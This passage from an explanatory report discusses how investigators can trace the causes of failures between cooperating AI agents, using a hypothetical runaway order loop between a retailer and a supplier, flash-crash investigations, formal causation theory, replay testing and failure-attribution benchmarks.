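Both rules are reasonable, but the supplier's agent based its demand reports on the retailer's own orders, which already included a safety margin. The retailer's agent then added the margin again each time, so its orders kept growing. If the reports had been based on shoppers' actual purchases, and these had stayed at 90 units, the retailer's agent would have ordered 117 units every time.

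Each company's log would suggest a more ordinary explanation:

| Log | Pattern | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Reported demand rises 17 percent a round, and the agent always adds 30 percent | Shoppers want more of the product |
| Supplier | Orders rise 17 percent a round, and the agent always reports 10 percent less than the last one | A customer is expanding, and the sales agent is being cautious |
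| Model router | The figures in the prompts rise, and the model's answers apply the same margin | The model is following its instructions |
| Warehouse company | Similar lookups for one product | Nothing unusual |

Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents can be beyond any single organization's controls. In this case, either company could have stopped the growth by itself, the retailer by cutting its margin below about 11 percent or the supplier by reporting less than about 77 percent of the last order. But neither company could have told from its own log that there was a problem to stop.

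An investigator with both logs could find this loop much as Eisen did, because the ratios never change. The loop would be harder to find if more companies were involved or if the agents' ratios varied.

### Two market crashes

Trading programs also respond to one another, and regulators can get detailed records of what they did. On October 15, 2014, the yield on 10-year US government debt, which falls when the debt's price rises, dropped from 2.02 to 1.86 percent in about six minutes, then recovered most of the drop in the next five. No news explained either movement. Staff from the U.S. Treasury and four other agencies investigated and published their findings in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

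Using data from the main electronic trading platforms, they could identify the participants and reconstruct trades and standing orders to the millisecond. They compared that day with 16 others, four of which were also volatile. They had no data on trades between dealers and their customers, or on the related markets for interest rate swaps and options.

Staff used these records to rule out several explanations. They found no giant mistaken trade and few of the automatic orders that traders set to limit their losses. An analysis of individual algorithms also showed that most of the trading firms' aggressive buying had increased their risk, so it was not mainly an attempt to offset the risk from their other trades.

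Staff found no single cause. Canceled orders slowed the futures exchange's system just before the sharpest price movements. Firms also traded with themselves unusually often, probably because algorithms at the same firm sometimes matched each other's orders. Self-trading made up 14.9 percent of trading in the 10-year security while its price was rising, against 5.6 percent on the comparison days. Staff could not say whether the cancellations or the self-trading contributed to the price movement.

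The price began to fall back at about 9:39 a.m., just as several large sell orders became visible. Futures traders could see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the market, so the rising price had revealed orders that were already there. Most of these orders never led to a trade. They could still have influenced any program that watched for them, but the records did not show which programs did.

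The pound's crash on October 7, 2016, left a similar gap. Shortly after midnight in London, the pound fell by about 9 percent against the dollar, then quickly recovered most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the official report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017). The report attributed the fall to a combination of factors, including the time of day and automatic selling connected with options. According to FX Markets' *BIS finds sterling crash was due to 'confluence of factors'*, the report used data from a currency trading platform and a futures exchange, including anonymized transactions.

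The currency platform normally handled only 5 to 10 percent of direct trading between pounds and dollars. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) used its data to estimate that the observed sell orders should have lowered the price by between 1.03 and 2.87 percent. The pound's 1.8 percent fall in the first 15 seconds was within that range, but the whole fall was several times larger than predicted. Some traders had stopped offering to buy, and a pause in futures trading may have discouraged others, but the researchers could not tell how much each factor mattered.

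In 2018, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) added to the evidence on the sterling flash crash with data on about 30,000 currency derivatives trades that dealers had made directly with clients and each other. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* says that researchers had not studied such traders during flash crashes, largely because their transactions are private. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) reports that dealers' activity in these derivatives had dropped from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million.

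The data also showed a feedback loop. Trouble in the main currency market spread to derivatives, which made it harder for traders in the main market to offset their risks. The regulator estimated that this loop worsened trading conditions in the main market by 12 percent, but it still could not say precisely what had started the crash.

Chris Salmon, then the Bank of England's executive director for markets, had made the same distinction a year earlier in his speech *Market Functioning* (2017). He said the Bank could describe how the crash unfolded, but that this "doesn't mean we can explain why it happened on 7 October". The new data explained more of how the crash grew, but did not establish what started it.

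### The dispute over May 2010

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The official US report put much of the blame on a large automated program for selling futures. Several groups of researchers later studied detailed records of the day, and three of their papers share the main title *The Flash Crash*.

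Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues had a record of every regular trade in the futures contract at the center of the crash, including the accounts on both sides. They found that high-frequency traders, who buy and sell very rapidly, had followed the same trading pattern as on the previous three days. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the links between markets, where traders normally keep prices in line by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. They suggest that this had broken down. The two findings are compatible but point to different weaknesses in the market.

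Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied millisecond records of standing orders as well as trades. The US government had alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, helped cause the crash with large sell orders he never intended to fill. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and concluded that Sarao's trading was probably not a necessary cause.

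The researchers could not rule out that Sarao's orders had frightened some traders away. This could have happened if other firms' programs were looking for signals in such orders, but the researchers could not check because they had no access to the programs' decision rules.

The recovery is also hard to explain. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to rise almost immediately afterward. Some researchers credit the pause. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a major share fund had been arriving increasingly late since about the start of the crash. Around the time of the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the point at which a public data feed began marking these reports as late. The marks could have reassured traders confused by old prices. The delays could also have been a harmless symptom of heavy trading.

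Detailed records did help with a narrower disagreement about what the large seller had done. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller had never submitted orders designed to trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from the seller, reported that half of its orders were of that kind. The disputes over Sarao and the recovery are about what other traders would have done in different circumstances, which logs don't record.

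### Where "but for" breaks down

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort law, which covers compensation for harm.

The test yields too many causes when applied to the growing order. Suppose the harm is that the final order exceeded 800 units. If the supplier's agent had reported 12 percent less demand in any one round, the final order would have been about 793. An opening order of 88 units instead of 100 would have had the same result. The opening order, the 13 orders that followed it and all 14 demand reports therefore pass the test, which makes 28 causes, not counting the agents' instructions.

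The 800-unit threshold also makes small differences look decisive. If the retailer had used a safety margin of 28 percent instead of 30, the final order would have been about 725 units. That makes the margin look like the sole cause, but a slightly lower figure from the supplier would also have prevented the problem.

The result of the test also depends on which alternative the investigator compares with what happened. If the supplier's agent had reported the last order in full, without its 10 percent discount, the final order would have been about 3,900 units. If it had reported steady purchases of 90 units, the final order would have been 117. The supplier could use the first comparison to argue that its rule reduced the harm, and the retailer could use the second to argue that the same rule caused it. The logs cannot settle the argument because they do not record what the supplier would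 have used instead of its rule.

In other cases, which philosophers call preemption, the test misses an obvious cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw fails the test.

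Agents could easily create the same problem. The retailer might also have a backup program that orders 900 units if the purchasing agent does not. If the agent orders 900 units, the backup program does nothing. The retailer would have bought 900 units even without the agent's order, yet the agent plainly caused the purchase.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with such cases by describing events as variables connected by equations. Let *A* be 1 if the purchasing agent orders and 0 if it does not. Let *B* be the same for the backup program, and let *P* be 1 if the retailer buys the goods:

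*B* = 1 − *A*

*P* = 1 if *A* = 1 or *B* = 1, and otherwise 0

In Halpern's modified definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if the event had been different and some chosen set of other variables had kept their actual values. The set can be empty.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

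In the example, *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and *P* = 1. Changing *A* to 0 makes *B* equal 1, so *P* stays at 1 and the ordinary "but for" test does not identify the agent's order as a cause. But if the investigator changes *A* to 0 and holds *B* at its actual value of 0, *P* becomes 0, so the agent's order is a cause. The backup program is not a cause because it placed no order.

Halpern's reason for holding the backup program still, even though it would have acted, is that people explain Suzy's responsibility by pointing out that her rock actually hit the bottle and Billy's did not. This seems right for explaining what caused the purchase. It is less useful for deciding what to fix, because a retailer that corrected only its purchasing agent would still have bought 900 units.

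Two causes can also operate together. Suppose two suppliers' agents send shortage warnings at the same moment, and either warning alone would have made the purchasing agent double its order. Neither warning passes the "but for" test, because the agent would have doubled its order without it. Halpern and Pearl's original approach can still count each warning as a cause, because the doubling would have depended on it if the other had been absent. Under Halpern's modified definition, the two warnings together are the cause, and each is part of it. An investigator can avoid choosing between these definitions by reporting that both warnings arrived and that either would have been enough.

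### Two models of the same log

These definitions do not tell an investigator which variables to include. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model and not in a closely related one. They regard this as a strength because it turns an argument about causes into an argument about which model better represents the world. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives an example in which Halpern and Pearl's theory improves on the "but for" test in one model. In another model of the same example, the theory gives the same answer as the test, and a candidate for blame is no longer a cause.

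The retailer and the supplier could each build a causal model that fits every entry in both logs, yet each conclude that the other's agent caused the large order. The retailer might treat its own margin as a normal background condition and the supplier's reports as a variable, while the supplier did the reverse. The investigator should include both companies' rules as variables, because either company could have changed its own.

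The simplest causal models do not allow feedback, in which two variables cause each other, as demand and orders seem to do here. Halpern and Pearl solve this by giving each event a time, so that the order in round 5 affects the demand report in round 6, and that report affects the next order. This works for 14 rounds if the investigator knows their sequence. A model of every response during the 2014 crash would be far larger, because messages reached the futures exchange at up to about 40 per millisecond.

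An investigator also needs to know the equations, which are the agents' decision rules. Halpern and Pearl's equations give one result for each set of inputs, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently on another run. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) cites a 2025 extension of their theory by Beckers to models whose equations allow more than one result. That could suit language models better, but someone would still have to find out how likely each result was.

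### How agents differ from trading programs

People investigating markets have some advantages that people investigating agents lack. All trading in the futures contract that Kirilenko and colleagues studied took place on one exchange, which recorded both sides of every trade. The retailer and the supplier have no shared exchange to record both sides of their dealings. Staff investigating the 2014 crash could also compare it with 16 other days in the same market, but two companies' agents may negotiate a particular contract only once.

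But the growing order is much smaller and slower than a market crash. One person could read all 14 rounds in an afternoon, and if the rounds were weekly, an employee would have had months to notice the trend. A pause of a few seconds may have helped in 2010 but would be pointless here. Requiring a person to approve any order more than double the original would have stopped the growth at round 5, when the order reached 219 units.

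Agents exchange words as well as numbers. A trading program responds to prices, quantities and delays, which researchers can measure and compare across thousands of trades. If the sales agent had written that other customers were buying early to avoid a shortage, that sentence might have affected the purchasing agent more than any demand figure. An investigator could find the sentence in both companies' logs but could not measure its effect from the logs alone.

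A trading firm can give a regulator its program's code, even if it will not show anyone else, but the retailer may have no equivalent. Its instructions to the agent might be only to keep enough stock, and the model might have arrived at a margin of roughly 1.3 each time without that figure being written anywhere. The investigator would then have to estimate the rule from the orders, as Eisen did from the prices. But demand rose in all 14 rounds, so the investigator could not tell from the logs what the agent would have ordered if demand had fallen.

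## Testing an explanation by replay and comparison

An investigator can find out how the purchasing agent would have responded to falling demand by giving it lower demand figures and seeing what it orders. This is a replay, which means running a recorded sequence again, with or without changes, to see whether the outcome recurs.

### From one agent to the whole chain

Before the first run, the investigator should decide what counts as the failure, such as a final order above 800 units. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, prefers a fixed rule like this to a language model's verdict, which would add errors of its own. The procedure then has five steps:

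1. Freeze the recorded inputs, so that the agent receives the saved messages and tool results instead of live ones.
2. Rerun one agent many times without changes to see how often it repeats the suspicious action.
3. Change one factor and run the agent the same number of times.
4. Rerun the whole chain with and without the change, letting the other agents respond to whatever the first one does.
5. Compare the failure rates.

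The fourth step is essential in the case of the growing order. In round 14 the supplier's agent reported demand of 693 units, and the retailer's agent added a 30 percent margin and ordered 901. If an investigator keeps that report fixed and cuts the margin to 10 percent, the retailer's agent orders 762 units, so the margin seems to explain little. But if both agents start again from round 1 with the smaller margin, each order is 0.99 times the last (0.9 × 1.1), and the final order is about 87 units.

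Shah describes five kinds of change, which an investigator could use like this:

| Change | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent decide again | Send the same prompt | Was the decision typical or a fluke? |
| Replace the agent's action | Repeat the previous order of 770 units | Would a smaller order have stopped the growth? |
| Replace a tool's result | Return 480 units in stock instead of 5,200 | Did the stock figure matter? |
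| Edit the agent's history | Remove a sentence about a coming shortage | Did the sentence matter? |
| Swap the model | Use a different model from round 14 on | Does the failure depend on the model? |

A run that succeeds after a change might have succeeded without it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens in a simulated back office, where agents handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They took 62 failed runs, restored each to the moment before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue five times. As a placebo, they repeated the agent's original action from the same point. When they picked the step at random, 27.7 percent of the placebo runs succeeded.

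Their results also show that a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the only cause. In one failed run, replacing the agent's email to a customer at step 43 led to success in five of five runs, compared with one of five for the placebo. Making the agent look up an order at step 34 led to success in three of five runs, compared with none for the placebo.

Restarting a run from an early step also reruns every later step, and those may go differently too, so the early step can seem to matter when it doesn't. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which letting the agent decide again still clearly changes the failure rate. The agent's decisions after that step no longer affect the outcome.

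Two steps may also cause a failure together. Suppose an order goes wrong only if both agents make a mistake, and each independently makes its mistake in 30 percent of reruns. Rerunning one agent's step while keeping the other's mistake lowers the failure rate from 100 to 30 percent, a drop of 70 points. The drop is the same for either agent, so the two drops add up to 140 points. But rerunning both steps lowers the rate by only 91 points, to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3).

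*Shapley values*, a method from game theory, correct this double counting. They average the drop a step produces when the investigator reruns it first (70 points) and second (21 points, from 30 to 9). Each step gets 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to 91. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points in an artificial case with the same total.

### Why identical runs differ

Some of the variation between runs comes from sampling, the partly random choice of each token. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the model always pick the most likely token. But hosted models can still give different answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

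The main reason is batching. Hosts process several customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on traffic. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

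A small numerical difference can decide a close choice between two tokens, which may change everything the model writes afterward. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this effect is especially strong in reasoning models, and that using a different number or version of graphics chips can also cause it.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a fixed random seed removes the variation from sampling but not from batching. LMSYS describes serving software that gives the same result regardless of batch size, but this only helps if the host runs it. Shah got exact repeats by running a model on a local machine with a fixed seed and one request at a time.

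The agent's surroundings change too. A model's name may now refer to a newer version, and a live stock lookup would return today's figure. A live ordering tool could even place a real order during the test. The table lists what to save and how to use it:

| Source of variation | What to save | What to do in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature, other settings and any seed | Run many times with different seeds |
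| Batching and hardware | The host, its serving software and its chips, if known | Alternate changed and unchanged runs, so that both meet similar traffic |
| New versions | Dated model version, system prompt, program code and the agent's memory | Restore the same versions, or report what replaced them |
| Live tools | Each tool's definition, inputs and results | Return the saved results and block real orders and payments |

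Exact repetition is useful for checking that the recording is complete. It doesn't help estimate a failure rate, because if the investigator fixes every source of variation, 100 runs will all give the same result.

Saved tool results don't help when a changed agent makes a request that the original agent never made. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that reruns tasks where possible and uses a language model to predict the outcome where it isn't, as with web browsing. Investigators can use such a prediction to help decide what to test next, but they should not report it as a replay result.

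### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agents' figures vary from run to run, and the final order passes 800 units in 30 of 100 runs with the original purchasing agent and 4 of 100 with a replacement. The difference is 26 percentage points, and its 95 percent interval is:

0.26 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 100) ≈ 0.26 ± 0.10

The interval is about 16 to 36 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a quarter as many runs, the interval would be twice as wide.

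If the replay matches the conditions of the incident and the measured rates are accurate, there is at least an 87 percent chance (26/30) that the replacement agent would have prevented the incident. The original failed 30 times and the replacement 4 times, so even if the original would also have failed in all 4 of those cases, the replacement would have avoided the original's other 26 failures. To find out what was wrong with the original agent, the investigator still has to swap its model, instructions and tools one at a time.

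Testing many factors produces false leads. If an investigator tests 20 factors that have no effect, there is a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will have a 95 percent interval that excludes zero. Any factor that stands out in a broad search needs a second test with new runs.

Rare failures require many more runs. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 100 runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a repair halved the failure rate, the investigator would need about 47,000 runs with the repair and 47,000 without it.

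### Can a model find the decisive step?

Running replays at every step of a long log would be slow, so researchers are testing whether language models can read a log and name the likely cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One.

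Three experts divided up the logs and spent about 84 hours labeling them. For each failure, they used their judgment, not replay, to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then compared several ways of having a model read the logs. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5 percent of the time. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing.

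Results improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, then follow the error through the map. It identified the right agent in 72.3 percent of the Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7 percent. But for logs of 33 to 130 steps, it identified the right step only 17.2 percent of the time.

*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results from several systems separately for the two parts of the dataset. The best step accuracy was 47.6 percent on logs from systems assembled by an algorithm and 29.3 percent on the longer logs from Magentic-One.

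Scores are higher on Who&When Pro, a later dataset whose creators planted the errors. On a sample of its text logs, Deng and colleagues named the right agent in 85.4 percent of cases and the right step in 80.3 percent. Planted errors are probably easier to find. The same model, when simply given the whole log, found the right step 69.7 percent of the time on Who&When Pro, compared with 17.9 percent on Who&When.

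A high score may also require no understanding of the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on some test sets. They also used replay to look for a decisive step in 596 failures by customer service agents, and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the task and no earlier action had made success impossible, but a model asked to name the decisive step in such a case will usually name one anyway.

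### When part of the log is missing

These tests give the model one log covering every agent. Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but omit much of what they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with records of both, along with details of each system's design. With the full records, the best method that only read the logs identified the right agent in 66 percent of failures and the right step in 30 percent. Without the agents' inputs and the design details, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised its step accuracy only from 30 to 33 percent.

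Links between agents' records may matter even more. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) reports a test of identifying the responsible agent after an incident. The score, which penalizes both missed and false accusations, was 29.7 percent with the protocols' own records and 95.5 percent with a trace linked across agents. That trace was designed for this kind of question, so ordinary tracing would probably help less.

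A company investigating alone has less evidence because its log stops at the trust boundary. A model that reads only the retailer's log cannot identify a faulty step inside the supplier's system, even if it does well on complete logs. It may pick the purchasing agent's acceptance simply because that is the most suspicious step in that log. Investigators should use the model's answer to choose where to start a replay, not to conclude which company caused the failure.

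### Replaying together

The retailer and the supplier could share signed logs, as Reid and colleagues propose. They could also replay the negotiation together, each hosting its own agent in a test environment, so neither would have to give the other its model, instructions or code.

The companies would agree on the starting point, what counts as a failure, the number of runs and the changes to test. A neutral coordinator would then decide which runs include a change and pass messages between the two agents. Where possible, neither company should know which runs contain a change to the other's agent. The warehouse company could supply its recorded stock figures or a simple simulation of its stock.

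Either company might be tempted to bring a better-behaved agent to the test. The coordinator could check for this by first giving each agent its recorded inputs and comparing its answers with the messages it sent during the incident, which the other company also holds. If the supplier's agent reported about 90 percent of the last order in October but reports 75 percent in the test, something has changed. Each company should also give the coordinator a hash of its agent's configuration before the runs begin.

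Comparing two versions over 100 runs each, with 14 rounds per run and two agents, would take 5,600 turns. At 10 seconds a turn, the runs would take less than 16 hours even if they happened one after another. But hundreds of runs could reveal the highest price the purchasing agent will accept, so the coordinator should keep the messages private and report only the agreed results.

If the supplier declines, the retailer can still replay its own agent against the supplier's recorded messages, but only until its agent does something new. Suppose the agent orders 99 units in round 1 instead of 117. The supplier's next recorded message gives demand as 105 units, which was 90 percent of 117 and doesn't match the new order. The retailer could write a stand-in for the supplier's agent that always reports 90 percent of the last order, but the log contains only rising orders, and the real agent might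 respond differently to falling ones. The retailer should try several plausible stand-ins and report whether they change the result.

A retired model causes a similar problem. An investigator may be able to run a saved copy if the model's weights are public. Otherwise, only the provider can bring it back, and testing its successor shows only how the successor behaves. Testing several other models in the same role can still help. If the order grows with all of them, the cause is probably not specific to the retired model, though that model could also have had faults of its own.

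### Stating what the replay found

A replay can show that a change would have made the failure less likely, but not who should have made that change. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent assigned to check facts misses it. Under Who&When's definition, the first agent is responsible because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would name the second because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. A replay might show that correcting either agent prevents the failure, so investigators would have to decide what each agent's job was to choose between them.

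Either the retailer or the supplier could have stopped the order from growing, but equal Shapley values would not mean that they should split the cost equally. The supplier may be to blame if the contract required it to report shoppers' purchases, or the retailer may be if the contract made it responsible for checking every revision.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends attributing a failure to the first upstream error for which the trace provides evidence. This helps investigators avoid blaming the last visible mistake, but it doesn't suit a feedback loop, where each agent may respond reasonably to the other and there may be no first error.

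An investigator should therefore state each finding separately, with its evidence, confidence and gaps. Findings about the growing order might look like this, using invented results from a joint replay:

| Finding | Evidence | Confidence | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order rose from 100 to 901 units in 14 rounds | Matching messages in both companies' logs | High | None that affects the total |
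| Basing demand reports on past orders contributed | The order passed 800 units in 30 of 100 unchanged runs and 1 of 100 with reports based on shoppers' purchases; difference 20 to 38 points | High | The test used simulated stock |
| Something about the purchasing agent contributed | 30 of 100 runs with the original and 4 of 100 with a replacement; difference 16 to 36 points | High | Nobody tested its model and instructions separately |
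| The supplier's warning of a shortage contributed | 30 of 100 runs with the warning and 25 of 100 without it; difference −7 to 17 points | Undecided | Too few runs to detect a small effect |
| A weaker model answered in round 14 | None | Undecided | The router's record had expired |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals. The fourth does not rule out an effect from the supplier's warning, because it includes effects of up to 17 points. The report should name any company that declined to participate and list the findings that might change if it did participate. A separate section should address whether either company breached the contract and cite the clauses that support each answer.
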